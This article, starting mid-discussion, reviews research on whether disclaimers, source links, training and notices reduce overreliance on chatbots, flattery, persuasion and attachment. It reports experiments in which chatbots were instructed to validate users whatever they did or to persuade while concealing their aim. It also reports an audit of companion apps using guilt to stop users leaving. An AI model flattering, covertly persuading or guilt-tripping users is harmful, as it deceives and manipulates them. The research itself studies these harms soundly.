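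Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this research and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They distinguish between a warning's effects on whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Most studies measure only the last. In one exception they describe, an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a general warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI but did not stop specific AI-generated falsehoods from influencing them. A company that surveyed its users after adding a disclaimer could likewise find that trust had fallen and wrongly conclude that the disclaimer was protecting them.

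### Warnings about a particular answer

Showing the same notice under every answer doesn't help users find the wrong ones. The third group in the experiment by Bo and colleagues saw advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. On the logic questions, they followed wrong advice less often (38% of the time, down from 56%). They also seemed to follow right advice less often (52%, down from 66%), though this drop could be due to chance. If both drops are real, the highlighting would do more harm than good with an AI that is usually right.

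The method may be part of the problem. The researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, but a low probability can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about the fact. Participants didn't know how the highlighting worked. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones.

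Contradictions in an AI's answer can warn people that it is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight hard questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. One answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

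Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and each belonged to a particular question, so those questions may have been easier. Still, the result suggests that software could look for contradictions and point them out. Unlike a general disclaimer, such a warning would appear only when there was some evidence of a problem.

A warning can also describe the kinds of tasks an AI tends to fail at. Blanchard and colleagues cite Cabrera and colleagues, who found that such descriptions helped people notice errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three areas. They also cite Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model's expressed confidence matched its accuracy. Both approaches require the company to know where the AI makes mistakes before it can tell users. Blanchard and colleagues consider the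 evidence promising but limited.

### Getting people to check

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most remedies for overreliance into those that encourage users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The simplest way to encourage users to weigh the evidence is to tell them to be careful. In Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*, people sorted images using mock AI advice that got worse during part of the experiment. Some were told to stay skeptical and review each piece of advice, an instruction that gave no clue about which advice was bad. According to the researchers' university, in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, the instruction did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

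Designers can force people to think by making the advice harder to use. The fourth group in the experiment by Bo and colleagues read arguments that supported an answer without stating it, or calculations without the last step. On the logic questions, people followed wrong advice less often, with the rate falling from 56% to 37%. But on the jars, where people had to finish the calculation, many ignored good advice as well. The share who moved their estimate at all toward helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and they spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to the question. Few users would want a chatbot that leaves its calculations unfinished.

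Kim and colleagues had more success with links to sources. They randomly varied whether Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
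| An explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers in the first row because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone made people more selective. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the comparison closest to real use is between the second and fourth rows. In that comparison, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by six points without reducing agreement with right ones.

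Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked ended up with the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The links may not explain the whole difference, because those who clicked may already have been more suspicious or more careful.

The links in this experiment were also unusually good. The researchers found that the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so links to irrelevant pages could increase overreliance among people who never open them.

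People may not check a fluent answer because it doesn't seem to need checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". It also cites research in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less often when they had access to AI. A reminder to check therefore has to overcome the impression that checking is unnecessary, and a link at least makes checking quicker.

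### Short lessons and longer training

Schools can teach people about AI errors before they encounter them. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school to read one of two texts about ChatGPT. One described only what ChatGPT is and what it does well. The other, which students spent about four minutes reading, also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. All the students then solved eight math puzzles with advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong on four of them.

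Students who had read the longer text adopted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they ignored 37% of the right advice, compared with 19% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. At those rates, the user in the worked example would get about 77 correct answers without the lesson and 70 with it.

A study of 36 students can't measure either effect precisely. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance, though those used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Students who took longer over their decisions adopted less of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice, which suggests that telling students to slow down wouldn't be enough.

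Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French students aged 13 to 15. Some attended a two-hour workshop where they learned why chatbots make mistakes, then practiced judging answers and rewriting prompts. Two days later, all the students used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

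Students from the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, while the other students accepted 67%. Both groups accepted most of the good prompts (74% and 79%), and the difference was too small to be reliable. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop students asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other students. Workshop students were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

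These results look more selective than those from the Estonian lesson, but the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable instead of individual students at random. They also excluded 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker students, the workshop group would look better than it should. The workshop also taught students to improve their questions, which is only part of recognizing a wrong answer.

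In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), people worked through a problem with a chatbot over several turns. Users' mistakes spread into the chatbot's replies, which made both its feedback and the users' final work worse. Training users in AI literacy and prompting made the chatbot less likely to copy their wrong rankings directly, but it did not stop their errors from spreading. Users may therefore need to change what they tell the chatbot, as well as doubting its replies.

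AI errors can mislead even people with extensive training. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program. They diagnosed fictional patients with the option of consulting GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers had secretly planted serious errors in the advice for one randomly chosen group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. Every physician had taken the program, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

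### When the chatbot speaks for an organization

A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds may trust the answer because it comes from the airline. Blanchard and colleagues looked for research on such advisers and found few direct studies in real settings. They also found no study that compared how closely people check different kinds of content, such as prices, medical guidance or company policy. The usual experiments with trivia and puzzles therefore can't show whether a customer would be more or less careful than the participants.

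An organization can also undermine its own warning by advertising a chatbot as reliable and then saying in small print that answers may be wrong, because users have reason to believe the advertisement. A disclaimer also does not necessarily protect the organization legally. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

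People sometimes fail to get or use correct information that an AI model could give them. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. On their own, the AI models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual methods. This may be because users left out symptoms or missed the important part of a reply. A notice that the AI can make mistakes wouldn't fix this, and it might lead people to disregard even more good advice.

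### Which approaches changed behavior

The table compares the four main approaches by what people did in these studies.

| Approach | Change in behavior | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | More selective on one logic task, no detectable change on diagnoses | The one positive result was barely significant |
| Warning tied to an answer | Less agreement with self-contradictory answers, while highlighted words may have reduced following in general | The contradictions were not randomly assigned |
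| Prompt to check | Links made people more selective, but an instruction to be skeptical did not help | Links were accurate, and most people never opened them |
| Training | More follow-up questions after a workshop, more right answers rejected after a short text | Small or imperfectly randomized studies |

The evidence is strongest for accurate links, because Kim and colleagues tested them in a randomized experiment and measured agreement with right and wrong answers separately. A company could also add a general disclaimer but has little reason to rely on it. Training is harder to judge. The two-hour workshop required an instructor, and nobody tested whether its effects lasted beyond two days.

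All of these experiments used older AI systems, and companies have since released much more capable models. Bo and colleagues, Puppart and Aru, and the physicians' trial used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The French students mainly used its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. Kim and colleagues collected their answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity in the summer of 2024.

This matters less for the several experiments in which people read fixed answers prepared by researchers. Those results depend mainly on how people react to confident text, which may not have changed much. But if newer chatbots make fewer mistakes, a general drop in trust leads users to reject more correct answers, as in the worked example. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, with fewer contradictions as obvious as the one about Brazil.

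*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice decisions with one right answer, while people often ask chatbots to draft an essay or a letter. A draft can be partly wrong, and a user may keep some sentences and change others, so researchers can't simply count how many answers users accept or reject. If an agent sends the letter itself, the user may not see the mistake or the warning in time.

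## Warnings about flattery, persuasion and attachment to chatbots

A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. It may take a user's side in a quarrel, argue for a policy on behalf of a campaign, or act as a companion that someone comes to depend on. A reminder to check important information doesn't help much in these cases, because there may be no factual claim to check. Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Several experiments have tested this notice and more explicit ones.

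### A banner about flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people became less willing to repair a personal conflict after discussing it with a chatbot that flattered and agreed with them. Four of these researchers then helped test whether a warning would prevent this.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, recruited people online who had been in a dispute, for example over excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. Each person discussed the dispute with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" whatever they had done. The final sample was 2,610 people, randomly assigned to four groups.

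One group saw no banner above the chat. The second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a banner that said the chatbot was AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence saying that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The table shows how each banner changed the answers compared with no banner, measured as Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally called small. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

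| What people reported | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling that they were in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
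| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery lowered trust slightly. The average person who saw the banner trusted the chatbot less than about 57% of those who saw no banner did (d = −0.18). But neither warning reliably changed how right people felt they were, or whether they thought they should apologize, make amends or change something about themselves.

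The study's title slightly overstates its results. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set d = 0.15 as the smallest effect they would care about. They would conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if the confidence interval ruled out a benefit that large. Two of the six intervals, both for willingness to repair the conflict, clearly meet this standard. A third, for the effect of "AI, not human" on how right people felt, ends almost exactly at 0.15. The other three, all for warnings about flattery, extend to benefits of 0.17 to 0.20, so those warnings could still have a small benefit.

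A benefit that small could still be worth having. In the large American trial of cigarette labels, pictures raised the share of smokers who tried to quit from 34% to 40%. That converts to a d of about 0.14 by a standard method, just below the threshold that Ibrahim and colleagues chose. With about 1,600 people per group instead of roughly 650, an estimated effect of 0.08 would have had an interval from about 0.01 to 0.15, which would have pointed to a real but small benefit.

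The contrast between trust and influence is also weaker than it looks. The estimated changes in how right people felt they were (−0.08 and −0.09) are only slightly smaller than the changes in how objective the chatbot seemed (−0.11). Ibrahim and colleagues did not report a test of whether these effects differ, so part of the contrast may exist only because some results fell just inside the usual cutoff for statistical significance and others just outside it.

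Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show what share of flattery's effect a banner removed. It also counted feeling less in the right as an improvement, although some participants had presumably behaved well. Tappin argues more broadly, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, that the measured harm of flattery depends on what the chatbot is compared with. A chatbot may look harmful compared with strangers on Reddit who criticize the user, but harmless or even helpful compared with a sympathetic spouse or an evening spent brooding alone.

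### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

A warning had a much larger effect when the chatbot was arguing for a policy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in late July. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, was told to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

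Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which had no information about which notice, if any, they had seen. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among people who saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both saying that they were talking to an AI.

The third group saw the same card with an extra box that began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The box named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and said that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim. The banner during the chat repeated that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points.

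The result for the plain AI notice is firmer than the one in the flattery experiment. The notice changed persuasion by an estimated 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat anything within 3.7 points as practically no difference, and the whole interval falls well inside that limit. Afterward, 97.8% of participants remembered the notice, but it gave them little new information, since 98% or 99% of people in every group, including the one without a notice, knew that they had talked to a chatbot.

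The fuller notice made people argue back more in their heads, rate the chatbot as more manipulative and feel about five points colder toward it. They didn't become significantly angrier or leave the chat early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

A notice in everyday use may not have the same effect. Participants had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds and saw it only once, so they had no time to get used to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive. They disclosed the aim, the method and the attempt at concealment together, and disclosing the concealment may have mattered a great deal, because people dislike learning that someone meant to trick them. An honest campaign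 would have no attempt at concealment to disclose, so it might lose less support.

Some participants who had read on a card that the chatbot would try to change their minds may also have been reluctant to admit that it had. A follow-up survey some weeks later that didn't mention the chatbot would show how much of the difference was real.

### A label on written messages

Most people in the British experiment could tell that they were talking to an AI, which may be why the plain notice had no effect. That explanation works less well for the result of *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 1,601 Americans received a message, written by GPT-4o, in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model,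 some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label.

Without a label, only 31% of participants thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had. The AI label therefore gave most participants new information, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. Yet it barely changed how persuasive the messages were. They raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96).

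The label did call the AI an "expert", which may have offset any distrust. Legally required notices don't include that word. The researchers had also asked for arguments based on evidence, which readers may judge on their merits whoever wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a label might matter more for messages that sound personal. For example, a reader who learns that a machine wrote a moving story about a sick child loses the main reason to be moved by it.

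### Distrust that blocks the truth

A warning that makes a chatbot less persuasive isn't necessarily a success, because chatbots can also persuade people of things that are true. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes means one less job for a citizen. Each person then discussed such a view for three rounds with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' position without making anything up.

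Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among participants who first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political party they opposed, it fell by 0.93 points, or 23% less. With a stronger warning that added true statements and a real photograph linking Sam Altman to that party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less than without a warning. The share who completely gave up the misconception dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%.

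A fourth group read a more even-handed notice stating that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. This notice had no detectable effect on persuasion, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of up to about 17%.

The economists' consensus is open to dispute, and DiGiuseppe and Robison relied on ChatGPT to identify it on each topic. Even so, their experiment shows that warnings can, in the last section's terms, reduce reliance without making it more appropriate. The warnings about the other party gave people no way to tell good arguments from bad ones, so they resisted a chatbot that was instructed to be truthful. The British experiment can't show whether its notice did better, because opinions about policy can't be scored as right or wrong.

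### Why some warnings worked

The table compares the results of the four experiments. They seem to fit the idea that a warning works if it states the chatbot's goal and fails if it only mentions a flaw, though they may not establish it.

| What the notice told people | Effect on the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|
| It is an AI | None detected in three experiments |
| It may be biased | None detected |
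| It may agree with you when you are wrong | None detected, though a small effect is possible |
| Its training data leans toward the party you oppose | Persuasion fell by 23% |
| It has instructions to change your opinion on this policy | Persuasion fell by about half |

The result in the fourth row doesn't fit that conclusion. The milder warning about the opposing party clearly reduced persuasion, even though it described an unintended flaw and said that companies design such systems to be neutral.

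A better explanation is that people need to know which way the chatbot leans. Someone who hears that it favors the other party, or that it will argue for a particular tax, knows which arguments to discount, unlike someone who hears only that it may be biased. This explanation fits four of the five rows. The exception is the warning about flattery, which also gave a direction, toward agreeing with the user.

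People may use that kind of information only when they want to resist. The two warnings that worked were about chatbots pushing people toward someone else's position, and in both experiments people responded by arguing back, whereas to resist flattery they would have to argue against themselves. The British data give this idea only limited support, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that their notice worked differently on people who initially opposed the policy.

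Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings that a warning banner doesn't change. Their warnings didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for, and earlier research found that flattery influences people even when they recognize it as insincere. They add that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects themselves.

Another possible reason is that a warning doesn't supply the information that the flattery left out. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats flattery as a sampling problem, in which the chatbot selects information that fits what the user already believes. A person who tells such a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend hears several reasons why she was right and nothing in the friend's favor. She can learn from a warning banner that the selection is skewed, but she still doesn't know what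 her friend would have said.

The difference may also come partly from how the researchers measured it. In the British experiment, halving persuasion amounted to a d of 0.25 because the initial effect was large. If flattery raises people's sense of being right by a d of 0.3, a warning that halved this effect would produce a change of 0.15, which the flattery experiment could easily have missed. The notices also differed in length, and a one-line banner is easier to ignore than a card that fills the screen for ten seconds.

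Researchers could separate several of these explanations by repeating the flattery test with a card that truthfully says of the chatbot people are using, "This chatbot has been instructed to say that you were right." If people still felt just as right, the problem would lie in flattery itself and not in the wording of the warning. But most companies couldn't honestly display such a card, because flattery usually comes from how they trained the model and not from an instruction.

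A notice could instead tell people what to do. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Don't Tell* that models flatter users much more when users make statements than when they ask questions, and more still when they sound certain. Turning statements into questions before the model answered reduced flattery more reliably than telling the model not to flatter. So a banner might advise, "Ask whether you were right instead of saying that you were." Nobody seems to have tested whether users would follow this advice.

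### Reminders that a companion is not human

Some people use chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. New York requires companies that offer these companions to tell users, at least once every three hours, that they are not talking to a person and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The reminders are based on the idea that people will become less dependent on a chatbot if they keep in mind what it is.

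In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, challenged this reasoning in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius warns that a reminder could make isolated people "feel even more alone". They based their opinion paper on other people's research and did not test any reminders themselves.

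The best-supported claim in these warnings is that people become attached to chatbots despite knowing what they are. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that many users puzzled over their real emotions toward something they knew was artificial. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), many participants recognized that the AI was artificial but described its care as genuine. *A.I., All Too Human A.I* (Ciriello, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews, surveys and social media posts and found that half of users saw their AI as a friend.

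These studies were mostly of people who had already formed a bond with a chatbot. They show that knowing a chatbot is software doesn't protect everyone, but they can't show how many other people stayed detached because they remembered it.

The two experiments with plain AI notices offer a better comparison because the researchers assigned the notices at random. In the flattery experiment, the notice "This chatbot is AI, not human" did not detectably change how understood or cared for people felt. In the British experiment, any effect of the notice on warmth toward the chatbot was smaller than about five points out of 100. These results support Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's doubts, although a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is very different from months with a companion.

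A label may matter more to people who don't already know they are talking to an AI. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) cites research in which people found artificial empathy convincing until they learned where it came from. This is a good reason to tell people at the start, but a weaker reason to remind them every three hours.

Some indirect evidence supports repeated reminders. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But people who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that chatting had a greater effect on their dealings with other people. If reminders made a companion seem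 less human, they might weaken that influence. However, the researchers measured how human the chatbot seemed without varying it, so something else about those users may explain the link. Reminders might also weaken good effects as well as bad ones.

### Whether reminders could do harm

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe three ways a reminder could backfire. The evidence for all three is weaker than the evidence that reminders may not work.

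People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine might therefore encourage the dependence it is supposed to prevent. But this is in tension with the claim that users already know it's a machine, since a reminder that tells them nothing new shouldn't give them much new reason to confide. It could still have some effect by bringing the fact to mind at the right moment.

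The other two concerns are about distress. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026) that people can draw comfort from a chatbot while feeling sad that it is artificial. A participant quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". People feel this kind of sadness without being reminded that a chatbot isn't human, so a reminder could plausibly bring it on, but no study has measured how often that happens or how long it lasts.

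The most serious worry is that telling a vulnerable person that their chatbot companion can't be reached in this world might lead them to consider suicide. One young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join a chatbot. This shows that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder ever caused one. Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who had written about moving to another reality. She says it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or whether stress and mental health struggles caused both. Even a small chance of this harm is a good reason to test the wording of reminders before showing them to millions of people, though it doesn't show that reminders do more harm than good.

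It is also uncertain how much harm there is for reminders to prevent. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggests that chatbot conversations can leave people lonelier. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted another student became less lonely, while a supportive chatbot helped no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Together with the Replika study, these results suggest that the average effect is somewhere between harmful and negligible. But an average can hide serious harm to the few people the reminders are meant to protect.

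A three-hour rule also sends the most reminders to the people who chat the longest, who may be the most attached. Laestadius wants researchers to find out when companies should send or pause reminders. Companies could help without breaking the law by randomly varying the reminders' wording, or by sending some users a reminder every hour and others every three hours. They would need to watch for signs of distress and stop if one version did harm.

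### What the laws require

The table sets three laws beside the closest evidence.

| Law | Notice | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Users must learn that they are interacting with an AI | Applies since August 2, 2026 | An AI notice left persuasion unchanged in the British experiment |
| New York's law on AI companions | A reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human and can't feel human emotion | In effect since November 5, 2025 | No trial of repeated reminders, and a similar banner did nothing detectable in one conversation |
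| California's SB 243 | Similar reminders, mainly for minors | Passed in October 2025, in effect since January 2026 | The experiments studied adults |

The New York date comes from the reference list of *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026). Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a New York Senate bill, S9051B, that would stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

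The laws still serve a purpose despite these results. People may have a right to know what they are talking to even if the knowledge doesn't change their minds, and some people can't tell, for instance on the phone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their findings don't apply to AI-generated posts in a social media feed, where users often don't know who or what made them. Even there, labels may change less than lawmakers hope. In a study by Gamage and colleagues, cited in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), labels on synthetic posts changed what people believed about the use of AI but had little effect on how they engaged with the posts. A company that tells users its chatbot is AI has not necessarily protected them from manipulation.

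Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose that the law also require a chatbot's operator to disclose what it is trying to persuade people of. Their model is the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots. Those rules require advertisements to name their sponsor and, if the sponsor used personal data to target people, to explain how.

Such a law would depend on operators telling the truth, so inspectors would need access to the instructions operators give their chatbots. Scammers would ignore the law. An honest campaign, such as a health agency using a chatbot to answer doubts about a vaccine, would have to announce its aim and might then persuade far fewer people. That loss seems acceptable when the alternative is to hide the aim, but a notice that simply described the chatbot as biased could drive away the same people without telling them anything useful.

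Lawmakers can also regulate what chatbots do. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that said they needed the user and made their love depend on how much the user put into the relationship. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps used tactics such as guilt to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye. Messages like these can work against a notice shown every three hours. Banning chatbots from guilt-tripping users who try to log off would protect even those who never read the notice.
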